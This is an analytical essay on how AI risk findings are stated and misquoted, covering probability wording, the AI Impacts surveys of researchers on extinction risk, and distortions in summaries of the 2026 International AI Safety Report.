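Confidence and likelihood are easy to confuse. A gambler can be very confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but have very little confidence in a stranger's tip that a horse has a 90% chance of winning. The International Report has no scale for either confidence or likelihood. When it says that AI will "likely" automate a wide range of cognitive tasks, readers have to decide for themselves whether this means 55% or 95%.

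Fixed definitions help only if readers apply them, and experiments suggest that many don't. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked 223 people to read sentences from an IPCC report and estimate the probabilities the authors had in mind. Their estimates were too close to 50%, with "very likely" taken to mean something less probable than the IPCC intended and "very unlikely" something more probable. Estimates differed from the official definitions even when the researchers gave people a copy.

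Putting the numbers in the sentence itself, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", worked better. Budescu and colleagues confirmed this in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (2014), with 25 samples from 24 countries, in 17 languages. Readers again interpreted the verbal terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. When they saw words and numbers together, their estimates came closer to the IPCC's definitions, and they distinguished better between the terms. The participants were members of the public, so the results may not apply fully to officials who read such reports professionally. But most people who hear about an AI report are not specialists either, and a table of definitions at the front wouldn't help them much.

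### A calibrated version

Suppose the writers of the next edition wanted to restate their loss-of-control finding in the IPCC's style. It might read:

> If safeguards remain as they are today, it is [term] ([range]%) that by [year] one or more general-purpose AI systems will operate outside anyone's control, and that regaining control will be impossible or cost more than [amount]. (Limited evidence, low agreement; low confidence.)

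The 2026 edition supports the words in the last bracket. Bengio and colleagues say that the evidence is still insufficient to determine how today's capabilities and tendencies would scale, and that opinion varies greatly. The rest of the sentence needs information that the edition doesn't contain:

- **A date.** A person might think loss of control very unlikely by 2030 and likely by 2100. The 2026 edition doesn't give a period for the experts' views.
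- **A threshold.** "Extremely costly" could mean a billion dollars or the shutdown of the internet.
- **Assumptions about safeguards.** An expert who expects strict regulation and one who expects none are estimating different things. The version above holds safeguards constant, which is a simple assumption but not a realistic one.
- **A probability, and a method for producing it.** The IPCC's authors can often use decades of measurements and many runs of climate models. For loss of control, the writers would have to ask experts.
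- **A group of experts.** "Low agreement" is more informative if readers know whether it describes the report's writers, machine-learning researchers in general or people who specialise in AI risk.

Under the IPCC's rules, the authors would probably report only low confidence and leave out the likelihood term, since they couldn't quantify it. That would still be an improvement. The claim that the systems of 2025 lacked the capabilities for loss of control was much better supported than any claim about future systems, because researchers could test the 2025 systems directly and the experts had agreed on the point in earlier editions. Using calibrated terms, the authors might have given it high confidence. Readers of the published text have to work out this difference in support from the surrounding paragraphs.

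In his closing note to the 2024 interim edition, Bengio wrote that the next report should, in some cases, be more explicit about how compelling particular pieces of research were, given their methods. The later editions mark sources from AI companies with an asterisk and describe gaps in the evidence, but they don't grade the strength of their findings on a common scale.

### Would numbers be worse?

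A good reason to leave the probability out is that a figure like 7% looks like a measurement. Nobody has observed an AI system permanently escape human control, so the figure would be a summary of guesses. Journalists and politicians would probably repeat it without that explanation. With a vague phrase, readers can at least tell that the estimate is imprecise. Bengio made a related point in 2024, when he wrote that expert opinion can offer guidance where research is scarce but cannot replace research.

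A single number could also misrepresent a divided field. Imagine 101 experts, of whom 51 put the risk at 0.1% and 50 put it at 50%. The median is 0.1%, but if one of the 51 switches to 50%, the median becomes 50%. Neither median describes the range of views in the group, and "opinion varies greatly" would be more accurate.

Choosing a number can also become political. Pouget and colleagues warn that findings may be diluted when policymakers help draft a report, especially when it assigns likelihoods to future scenarios. They mention accusations that the IPCC has made overly optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise. The danger is smaller in the International Report because governments don't approve its text, but a prominent estimate of the risk of catastrophe would increase the pressure on its writers.

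These are strong reasons not to print one official probability of loss of control, but weaker reasons to leave out numbers altogether. "Likely enough to merit attention" also implies a probability, and each reader supplies a different one. A civil servant used to planning for floods might imagine 1% a year, while someone who has just read an article about extinction might imagine 30%. Budescu's experiments suggest that such misreading is common even when the words have official definitions, which these words lack.

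The writers could avoid both problems by publishing the spread of answers to a precise question. In an invented example, they might report that of 200 named or described experts, 60 put the chance of a defined event by 2035 below 1%, 90 put it between 1% and 10%, and 50 put it above 10%. A real breakdown would show how divided the experts were without implying that anyone had measured the risk. The answers would still be opinions, and they would depend on whom the writers asked and how they worded the question.

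## What did surveys of AI researchers find, and how were they misquoted?

The best-known survey of AI researchers is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts has run since 2016. Respondents are people who publish at leading AI conferences, and they estimate when machines will reach various milestones and how likely advanced AI is to turn out very well or very badly. One result from 2022 became the slogan that half of AI researchers believe there is at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction. The survey did find something like this, but the result came from 162 people, and the question they answered also covered outcomes other than extinction.

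### Who answered, and what they said

The 2016 survey went to people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. AI Impacts repeated it in 2022 with almost identical questions. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the team contacted about 4,271 people, from a random half of those who published at the 2021 conferences. It received 738 responses, some of them partial, for a 17% response rate.

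For the 2023 survey, the team wrote to authors at six venues instead of two and offered them $50 each. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that 2,778 people responded, or 15% of those with a working email address. Katja Grace, who has led all the surveys, ran another in 2024, but its results were still "coming soon" when AI Impacts published its *FAQ* on the survey's methods in October 2025. The FAQ gives no figure for the 2016 response rate but describes it as somewhat higher than in 2023.

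Every participant received a question about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Participants had to assume that somebody would eventually build it and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5% in all three surveys. The mean was 9% in 2016, 14% in 2022 and 9% in 2023.

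"Extremely bad" could cover many things, so in 2022 the team added two narrower questions and gave each to a random subset of participants. The first was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second was how likely human inability to control future AI systems was to cause this. In 2023 the team added a third version, limited to the next 100 years.

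| Question | Answers, 2022 | Median, 2022 | Answers, 2023 | Median, 2023 | Gave at least 10%, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 559 | 5% | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 149 | 5% | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 162 | 10% | 661 | 10% | 51% |
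| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | – | – | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The last column is the source of the claim that between 38% and 51% of researchers see at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. In one passage, Grace and colleagues write "greater than" 10% instead of "at least". That can't be right for the control question, because if 51% of people had answered more than 10%, the median would have been above 10%.

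The control question had a higher median than the general question in both years, which is strange because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI might destroy or disempower humanity, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. In 2022, AI Impacts suggested that this could be noise, since different people answered the two questions, or a well-known error in which people find a specific story more probable than a general one. The gap is also smaller than it looks. In 2023, 47% of people gave at least 10% on the general question, and 51% did on the control question. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, crossing the halfway mark was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

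In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, although 48% of that group gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. In the 2022 survey, a quarter of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero.

### From 162 answers to "half of AI researchers"

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, did the most to make the 2022 result famous. In their 2023 talk *The AI Dilemma*, they said that 50% of AI researchers believe there is at least a 10% chance that humans "go extinct from our inability to control AI". They repeated the figure and compared AI to a plane, asking whether people would board if half the engineers who built it said there was a 10% chance that everyone on board would die in a crash.

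That April, Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, took the claim further in a TIME magazine article, *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (Tegmark, 2023). He wrote that, according to a recent survey, half of AI researchers put the chance of AI "causing human extinction" at 10% or more. He opened the article with an imaginary asteroid that half of all astronomers considered just as dangerous. Later he repeated the figure without mentioning a survey, though he still linked to the AI Impacts page.

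By the time the result appeared in TIME, a finding about survey respondents had become a claim about AI researchers in general. The 162 respondents had published at one of two conferences, agreed to take the survey and reached this question. They may well resemble other AI researchers, but the survey did not show that.

The phrase "Half of AI researchers believe" also presented survey guesses as settled beliefs. A median of 10% does mean that about half the respondents answered 10% or more. But in its introduction to the questionnaire, AI Impacts warned of "substantial uncertainties" and asked people for their "current best guesses". Someone who entered 10 because the form required a number may not have reached any conclusion. "Believe" sounds like a shared view reached after study, as engineers might reach after inspecting a plane.

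Finally, some quotations shortened "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to "extinction". A researcher who expects AI systems to take over every important decision while people live comfortably but without power could give a high probability in answer to the survey question and a very low one for extinction alone. AI Impacts says it doesn't know how respondents divided their estimates between these outcomes. It sees some evidence that the share for literal extinction was low, because several respondents mentioned other catastrophes in their written comments.

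Tegmark also left out the inability to control AI, which Harris and Raskin had kept. Without it, his sentence describes the general question, for which the median answer in 2022 was 5%. Perhaps he was thinking of the question about "extremely bad" outcomes, to which 48% of 559 people answered at least 10%. That would be a better basis in some ways, because more people answered it, but they assumed that high-level machine intelligence would exist, and the question mentioned extinction only as an example.

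An accurate version would be that, in 2022, half of the 162 machine-learning researchers who answered the question saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment because people fail to control AI. This is much harder to remember and too long for a slide, but a short version doesn't have to be so inaccurate. In a television report, *AI 'race to recklessness' could have dire consequences*, the anchor Lester Holt referred to a survey of AI researchers in which "nearly half" saw at least a 10% chance of "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction". That is close to the 48% result, though viewers might still think the survey covered the whole field. Raskin then repeated the claim about 50% of the engineers.

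According to Sundin (2023), in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari claimed in the New York Times that over 700 academics had answered the question. More than 700 people took the survey, but fewer than a quarter of them answered this question. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), citing Wikipedia, gave AI researchers' mean estimate of "extinction risk within 100 years" as 14.4%. The median for the same question was 5%. Both numbers can be correct, since a minority of very high answers raises the mean a lot, but a reader who sees only the mean could think the typical researcher's estimate is almost three times as high as it is.

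Some of the later debate has relied on individuals' estimates instead of surveys. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, and compared this with Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20%. Individual estimates avoid disputes over response rates, but the views of three or four famous people can't show what thousands of less famous people think.

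### Errors in the other direction

Some reports have made researchers seem less worried than they were. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* gave 5% as the mean answer in 2023, but it was the median. The mean for the general question was 16.2%, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports. The 5% is a probability, not a share of researchers, so it would be a worse mistake to conclude that only 5% of them see a serious chance of extinction. Nearly half of those who answered that question put the probability at 10% or more.

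Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* made several errors. The headline presents the median answer as researchers' joint view and omits disempowerment. The article describes the 5% as the chance that AI will become "uncontrollable", though the question about control had a median of 10%. It also says that roughly half of the optimists gave extinction a "non-zero" chance, when roughly half gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

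In a different survey, researchers at University College London asked AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and received 3,718 answers. About 3% named existential risk. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answers the title question with "Our survey suggests not". That doesn't follow, because a person can worry most about misinformation and still think that AI has a 10% chance of ending humanity. Even malicious use, the most common answer, came up in only about 11% of responses, which doesn't show that AI researchers are unconcerned about it. The survey does show that extinction isn't most researchers' main worry. This is compatible with the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which 86% of respondents thought that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

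### Was the response rate 4%?

Mathias Sundin published a rebuttal of Harris and Tegmark in May 2023. He was right that they had overstated the result. His main argument was that the question had "a response rate of four percent", because 162 is about 4% of 4,271. Readers would naturally assume from this that AI Impacts had asked 4,271 people the question and that 96% had declined to answer.

AI Impacts showed the question only to a random subset of the people who took the survey. Grace and colleagues report that over 90% of those who saw any given question answered it, so at most about 180 people can have seen this one. The 4% figure is calculated as if the respondents who never saw the question had declined to answer it, so it is misleading in much the same way as the claim it was meant to correct.

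Asking fewer people makes the result less precise. With 162 answers, the usual margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, so the share of all survey-takers who would have answered 10% or more was probably between 42% and 58%. But the smaller sample doesn't bias the result, because the people who saw the question were chosen at random.

The overall response rate of 17% is a little too high, though, because some people stopped before the end. AI Impacts dismisses this concern because 95% of the people who started the 2023 survey finished it, but only 73% did in 2022. The extinction questions came near the end in 2023, and if they also did in 2022, some people who would have been asked the control question never reached it. The 536 people who finished in 2022 were about 12.5% of those contacted. If more than 90% of them answered the questions they saw, a fair response rate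 for the control question would be at least 11%, nearly three times Sundin's figure.

Response rates like these are common in surveys of experts. Another survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), went to 1,090 people, and 10% responded. AI Impacts gives a rate of 4% for a large 2025 survey by O'Donovan and others, which appears to be the one Karanam describes. So a survey that really did have a 4% response rate provided evidence that researchers are not worried about extinction.

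### What the missing answers could hide

Most of the people contacted didn't take part, and nobody knows what they would have answered. Non-response bias is the error caused by differences between people who answer a survey and those who don't. The simplest way to see how large it could be is to assume nothing about the people who didn't respond.

In 2022, 81 of the 162 people gave an answer of 10% or more. If all of the other 4,109 people contacted would have given less than 10%, the share of people contacted who saw at least a 10% chance would be 81 out of 4,271, or about 2%. If all of them would have given 10% or more, it would be 4,190 out of 4,271, or about 98%. Without assumptions about their answers, the share could be anywhere between these two figures.

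We can narrow this range somewhat by assuming that roughly half of all 738 respondents would have answered 10% or more, which is reasonable because chance decided who saw the question. The limits are then about 9% and 91%, a range still far too wide to be useful. The 2023 survey had almost four times as many respondents, but its response rate was 15%, and 51% of those asked the control question answered 10% or more, so its limits are about 8% and 93%. A bigger survey reduces the error due to chance, but it can't show the opinions of people who don't reply.

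To get any further, we have to assume something about how the people who replied differ from the rest. Suppose that worried researchers, meaning those who would answer 10% or more, are three times as likely to take the survey as the others. Imagine 2,200 researchers, of whom 400 are worried and 1,800 are not. If 30% of the worried researchers and 10% of the others reply, the survey gets 120 worried respondents and 180 others. It then finds that 40% of respondents are worried (120 of 300), but the true share among all the researchers is about 18% (400 of 2,200).

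In general, if a survey finds a share $q$ and worried people are $k$ times as likely to reply, the true share is

$$p = \frac{q}{q + k(1 - q)}.$$

If $q$ is 40%, the true share is 31% when worried people are one and a half times as likely to reply as unworried people, and 25% when they are twice as likely. The bias could also go the other way, and if unworried people were three times as likely to reply, the true share would be 67%.

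In the imaginary example, 300 of 2,200 people reply, which is about 14% and close to the real rate in 2023. A response rate of 15% therefore can't rule out a threefold difference, so we need evidence about who replied.

### Did worried researchers reply more often?

People who know that a survey or event is about extinction and choose to take part can be very different from researchers in general. Before a public event on AI existential risk at Harvard, organisers asked the audience a slightly altered version of the general question. The mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference partly to self-selection, along with changes to the question and two more years of AI progress.

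AI Impacts tried to prevent this by keeping its invitations vague. The 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. But it linked to earlier surveys, which some recipients had probably heard of. People could also leave after seeing the first few pages, and 492 did so without answering anything. But even if all 492 would have answered below 10%, counting them would only reduce the share answering 10% or higher from, say, 40% to 34%. A large bias would have to come mainly from people who never opened the survey.

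Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 589 people who hadn't replied and compared them with 369 who had. People in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. People with at least 1,000 citations and people in Asia were also under-represented. These differences are real but much smaller than threefold, and they don't all shift the result in the same direction. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave higher estimates of the risk, so including more of them would have raised the result.

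The best evidence on whether people took the survey to raise the alarm comes from a question about how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose "a great deal", the answer one would expect from people who work on AI safety. Those who had thought about it little or very little are unlikely to have taken the survey for that reason, yet their median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was still 5%.

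This makes it very unlikely that campaigners produced the 5% median, but a moderate bias could still exist. The test doesn't cover people who skip the survey because they dislike this kind of research. AI Impacts asked non-respondents in 2024 why they hadn't taken part, and two of the 12 who replied said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such work, such as advocacy for slowing AI down. Twelve replies are too few to show how common this motive is.

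### Framing and sampling

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey's questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". To answer some of them, respondents had to assume that machines would one day outdo humans at every task, which not every AI researcher accepts. He thought people could cite almost any answer to such questions to support an alarming conclusion.

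Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He complained that the survey asked about extinction without specifying how or when it would happen, or what the AI would be able to do. The one-sentence statement on extinction has much the same weakness, but survey participants also had to put a number on the risk.

Other critics questioned the sample and the funding. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", noted that AI Impacts hadn't included the main AI ethics conferences. She also suspected that busy senior people would ignore the invitation, as she had. AI Impacts has received money from funders associated with effective altruism, including Open Philanthropy, which paid for part of the 2023 survey. Some researchers thought this had influenced the questions.

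Grace replied that it is important to know whether AI researchers believe in existential risk, and that at least one survey should include the question. The survey also covered more ordinary dangers, and half of the respondents answered questions about misinformation, inequality and similar risks before they saw any mention of extinction. AI Impacts said that it had little reason to please anyone because funding for such work was easy to find, and that it spent much of the money on paying respondents, which was meant to reduce bias.

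Mitchell was partly right about senior researchers, since people with many citations were less likely to reply. But Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on estimates of an extremely bad outcome. The survey can't show how researchers at ethics conferences would answer, because "AI researchers" in these results means people who publish at technical venues. Researchers at ethics conferences might give lower numbers for extinction or object to the question.

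The survey's results support part of the complaint about framing. In 2023, respondents expected a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For every *occupation*, the date was 2116, even though an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. Dates also depended on the form of the question. People asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50% gave an answer about 17 years away, while the probabilities that others gave for fixed years implied 34. If such small changes can move an answer by decades, different wording might also have changed a figure of 5% or 10% for extinction considerably. In 2019, Zhang and others asked a similar question of authors from the same two conferences, and the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%.

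The most extreme case comes from Karger and others, who asked members of the public about existential risk from AI in 2023. Some of them first saw examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and gave estimates nearly a million times lower than the others did. If AI researchers respond the same way, an answer of "5%" might only mean "small". AI Impacts doubts this, because someone with a tiny probability in mind would be more likely to type 0 or 1 than 5. It also found that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. These are decent arguments, but showing the lightning example to a random half of the researchers would be a better test.

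Dietterich doubted that most respondents were analysing the risk carefully, and wanted funders to pay for research that would. AI Impacts agrees that the numbers are rough guesses. Its main defence of the survey is that people often used to assume that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. Even the lower limit of 2%, which represents 81 people, is enough to disprove that. But the claim that half of AI researchers are worried requires an assumption about the thousands who didn't reply.

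## What gets lost when findings are summarised?

The claim about "half of AI researchers" became inaccurate after other people began citing the survey. A finding can also change within the document that reports it, because the document usually describes it several times at different lengths. The 2026 edition of the International Report is 220 pages long, according to Transformer. Each section opens with a box of "key information", the report has an executive summary of about three pages, and the chair's office also issued a press release. Most busy readers probably start with one of these short versions, and two of the numbers in those versions differ from the original sources' findings.

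### Six per cent of what?

The section on human autonomy cites a study of clinicians who had started to work with AI. In the key information box, Bengio and colleagues write that the clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower "following several months of exposure to AI-assisted diagnosis". In the body of the section, they write that it had dropped by 6% three months after the AI was introduced.

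Budzyń and colleagues carried out the study at four centres in Poland that introduced software to help doctors spot polyps during colonoscopies, which are camera examinations of the bowel. The doctors still did some examinations without the software. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports the results of these unassisted examinations. In the three months before the software arrived, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%).

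The rate therefore fell by 6 percentage points, or 21% of the original rate. A reader who takes "6% lower" in its usual sense would subtract 6% of 28.4% and get 26.7%. That reader would expect about 17 fewer patients with a detected adenoma per 1,000 examinations, but the study's rates imply 60 fewer, so the short version made the finding look much smaller than it was. Another review, *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy*, avoids the problem by giving both the absolute and the relative fall, although its second rate, 22.1%, doesn't match the counts of 145 and 648.

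Other missing details would make a reader more cautious. The study was a before-and-after comparison without randomisation, so the season, other trends over time or a different mix of patients could explain some of the fall. The researchers still found an association with AI exposure after adjusting for other factors, but the size of the fall was uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. *Augmentation or erosion?* identified no other study with direct evidence that clinicians lose skills this way. "Ability" is also an interpretation, because the study measured how often doctors found an adenoma, which depends partly on how many of their patients had one.

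"Several months of exposure" also overstates how long the doctors had used the software. The second period began when the software arrived, so they had used it for at most three months, and for about six weeks on average if the examinations were spread evenly.

The most important omission may be the kind of AI. The software in the Polish study only detects polyps, whereas the International Report is about general-purpose AI. The study is relevant because people may come to rely on chatbots in a similar way, but Bengio and colleagues don't point out that applying it to chatbots requires an extra inference.

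In February 2026, lawyers at Covington summarised the report on their blog, Inside Privacy. They wrote that clinicians' rate of detecting tumours during colonoscopy was 6% lower after several months of performing the procedure with AI assistance. They correctly described the measure as a rate, but left out another condition of the finding, which is that the doctors were working without AI when the researchers measured it. A reader could easily conclude that the software makes doctors worse while they are using it.

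### Seventy-seven per cent, found by whom?

Bengio and colleagues write in the executive summary that in one competition "an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities present in real software". This was the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the August 2025 final, seven teams entered systems that had to find and repair security flaws in open-source programs without human help.

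The 77% is based on flaws that the organisers had planted in real programs. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK*, a detailed analysis of the contest, that most of the flaws were made by hand and modelled on old ones, so that the AI models could not just reproduce them from their training data. A few were genuine flaws that nobody had yet reported.

The 77% is also the combined result of all seven teams. Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the slides that the contest's manager showed at the award ceremony, lists it under "competition aggregate results". The teams had found 54 flaws, and the organisers then believed there were 70. The organisers later recounted the total as 63, and DARPA's results page, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), corrected the share to 86% in an editor's note.

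The best single system did less well than either percentage suggests. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper by the system's developers, reports that it found 43 of the 63 planted flaws, or 68%. Bengio and colleagues cite both this paper and DARPA's results page, so they had the information to distinguish the best system's result from the combined result of all seven.

| Where the claim appears | Who found the flaws | Which flaws | Share found |
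|---|---|---|---|
| Carney's slides | All teams together | Planted by the organisers | 77% (54 of 70) |
| DARPA, after the correction | All teams together | Planted by the organisers | 86% (54 of 63) |
| *ATLANTIS* | The winning system | Planted by the organisers | 68% (43 of 63) |
| International Report, body | "One AI system" | Introduced by the organisers | 77% |
| International Report, key information | "An AI agent" | "In real software" | 77% |
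| International Report, executive summary | "An AI agent" | "Present in real software" | 77% |

The version in the body is the best of the three in the International Report. Bengio and colleagues wrongly credit one system with the result there, but they make clear that the percentage refers to flaws the organisers had introduced and that the competitors also used conventional security tools.

If a summary leaves out that the organisers planted the flaws, the claim becomes one that nobody could have tested. Calculating what share of the flaws in real software a system has found requires knowing how many there are. The organisers had a list of the flaws they had planted, but nobody has a list of the real ones. The teams also found 18 real flaws, which could be most of those in the programs or a tiny fraction of them.

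According to the key information box, the result also placed the AI agent "in the top 5% of over 400 (mostly human) teams". The quotation fits a different contest, AI vs. Humans, which Petrov and Volkov (2025) describe in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*. In March 2025, 403 teams registered for it, and the best AI agent came 20th. The quotation can't refer to DARPA's contest, in which 42 teams competed for seven places in the final and all the finalists were autonomous systems. Bengio and colleagues cite Petrov and Volkov's paper elsewhere in the same section, so they probably merged the two contests by mistake.

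The contests tested quite different skills. In AI vs. Humans, the agent solved 19 of 20 puzzles in cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its original code). It didn't have to search large, real programs for flaws. The ranking also depends on who counts as a competitor. Of the 403 teams, 245 solved nothing, and among the other 158 the best agent was in the top 13%. In a larger contest a week later, the same agent solved only 20 of 62 challenges.

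Even a correct percentage wouldn't show how much of the success was due to AI. Zhang and colleagues tested a fuzzer, a conventional tool that runs a program on altered inputs until one makes it fail. Under laboratory conditions, the fuzzer found 34 of the 63 planted flaws without a language model. The finalists found 54, including 22 that the fuzzer missed. Zhang and colleagues attribute those 22 mainly to language models, but older technology could find the other 32. The organisers also helped the systems by telling them to examine recent code changes that contained 30 of the planted flaws.

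But the results may also understate what the systems could do. The second- and third-placed systems stopped working partway through the final, and a bug made the winning system unavailable for one group of challenges. Zhang and colleagues conclude that stability and accuracy decided the ranking, so a low score could result from a crash.

An accurate short version could read: "In a 2025 contest, seven AI-assisted systems together found 54 of 63 flaws that organisers had planted in real software; the best found 43." This is about ten words longer than the sentence in the executive summary, but it is no less impressive and would give a minister a much better idea of what happened.

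DARPA and the press also made mistakes. On its corrected page, DARPA writes that the teams patched 68% of the vulnerabilities they had identified. They patched 43, which is 68% of the 63 planted vulnerabilities but 80% of the 54 they identified. Nextgov's *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity* (2025) reported that the teams had "uncovered 70 synthetic vulnerabilities". The organisers had originally given 70 as the total number planted, so the article implied that the teams had found them all.

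Nextgov also wrote that the teams' models patched flaws in 45 minutes on average. In DARPA's account, 45 minutes was the average time the teams took to submit a patch, and many patches didn't work. According to Zhang and colleagues, only about 32% of one finalist's patches and 23% of another's were correct, though 84% of the winner's were.

### From a correlation to a cause

Summarising can change a finding's wording as much as its numbers. In the body of the section on autonomy, Bengio and colleagues describe a study of 666 people in which those who used AI tools more heavily scored lower on a questionnaire about their own critical thinking. This is a correlation, and it could arise because people who dislike thinking hard are keener to use AI. Bengio and colleagues call the research "nascent" and say it needs support from further studies.

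The executive summary states that early evidence suggests reliance on AI tools "can weaken critical thinking skills". This turns a correlation into a causal claim, although "early evidence", "suggests" and "can" still convey doubt. The colonoscopy study is somewhat better evidence that using AI affects a skill, but the skill it tested was finding polyps, not critical thinking.

The German technology news site heise online removed one more qualification. Its article *AI Safety Report 2026* reported initial findings that dependence on AI tools "weakens critical thinking". It also stated that AI use "is increasingly impairing people's ability to make informed decisions", where Bengio and colleagues had written that AI use "may affect" this ability. The English article was translated from German with what the site calls technical assistance and then checked by an editor, so the translation may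 have added some of the certainty.

These changes are small, and a writer could defend most of them as ordinary paraphrase. But someone who reads only the news article is told that AI is harming people's judgement, while the evidence in the full text includes a questionnaire in which people rated themselves.

The heise online article is more misleading about loss of control. It left out the judgement that current systems lack the capabilities for it and reported only that the risk "still exists", which suggests that today's systems already pose it. Bengio and colleagues also wrote that early evidence showed no overall effect on employment so far. The article reported this as an indication that employment "may not decrease", which sounds like a forecast.

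The International Report sometimes combines two numbers to produce a new one. It cites OpenAI's estimate that around 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs consistent with an acute mental health crisis, such as psychosis or mania. It multiplies this by 700 million weekly users and reports that about 490,000 "vulnerable individuals" use these systems each week. The multiplication is correct, but a user who shows signs of a crisis may not be in one. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged just one user in 10,000, about 70,000 of the 490,000 would be mistakes. The larger number looks like a count of people, so readers are less likely to recognise it as an estimate from a company's data than if they had seen the percentage.

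### How outlets described the report

Although Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations, heise online wrote that the report "calls for" stronger critical infrastructure, tools for detecting AI-generated content and institutions better able to respond to new threats. All three appear in the executive summary as examples of measures that can help society absorb shocks. The mistake is understandable, given the mild recommendations elsewhere in the report. It still matters to a government deciding where to spend money, because a list of options doesn't show that the experts compared them with alternatives.

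CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* made a milder version of the same mistake. It described the report as "urging evidence-based policymaking", while Bengio and colleagues wrote only that they aimed to support informed policymaking. Few people would object to the recommendation, but attributing it to the report makes the report look like advocacy.

In its headline, heise online calls existing AI safety practices "insufficient". Bengio and colleagues describe serious weaknesses in these practices and say that current techniques can't make AI reliable enough for many high-stakes settings. But they also say that general-purpose AI systems are, on the whole, becoming more reliable, secure and trustworthy. Whether practices are sufficient depends on how much risk a society will accept, and the report doesn't set an acceptable level.

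Several outlets also misdescribed the people behind the findings. CADE wrote that more than 100 independent experts "nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations" had guided the report. Those countries and organisations nominated only the Expert Advisory Panel, which made up a minority of the experts. heise online referred to experts from "more than 30 countries", perhaps shortening "more than 30 countries and international organisations".

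Inside Privacy credited all of the more than 100 experts with writing the report, and the report's own wording is partly to blame. Bengio and colleagues describe a writing team of "over 30 members" on one page, but a few pages later they write that it "included over 100 independent experts", among them the advisory panel. The press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026), describes the report as "backed by" the panel, which is as ambiguous here as it was in the Singapore Consensus.

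Some summaries avoided these mistakes without needing much space. Inside Privacy said that the report makes no specific policy recommendations and that experts' views on loss of control vary widely. The Australian government's web page about the report also includes the point about recommendations, in an introduction only a few sentences long.

### Keeping the finding intact

The key information box on autonomy also contains a good short summary. Directly below the colonoscopy study, Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct the AI's errors when doing so took extra effort or when they had a more favourable attitude towards AI. Their single sentence includes the study's design, size and task, and the conditions in which the effect appeared.

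The colonoscopy finding could have been summarised the same way: "In an observational study at four Polish centres, doctors working without AI found adenomas in 22% of colonoscopies after the centres introduced polyp-detection software, down from 28% before." Giving both rates prevents confusion between percentages and percentage points, and lets readers calculate the relative fall. For contests, a count such as "43 of 63" is usually safer than a percentage, because the writer has to decide which 63 things are being counted.

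Some experimental evidence supports putting this information in the sentence itself. In Budescu's experiments, readers understood the IPCC's probability terms better when the numbers appeared beside them. Those experiments were about probabilities, so they don't prove that including counts or study designs would also help, but readers who don't apply a table of definitions are unlikely to look up a denominator either.

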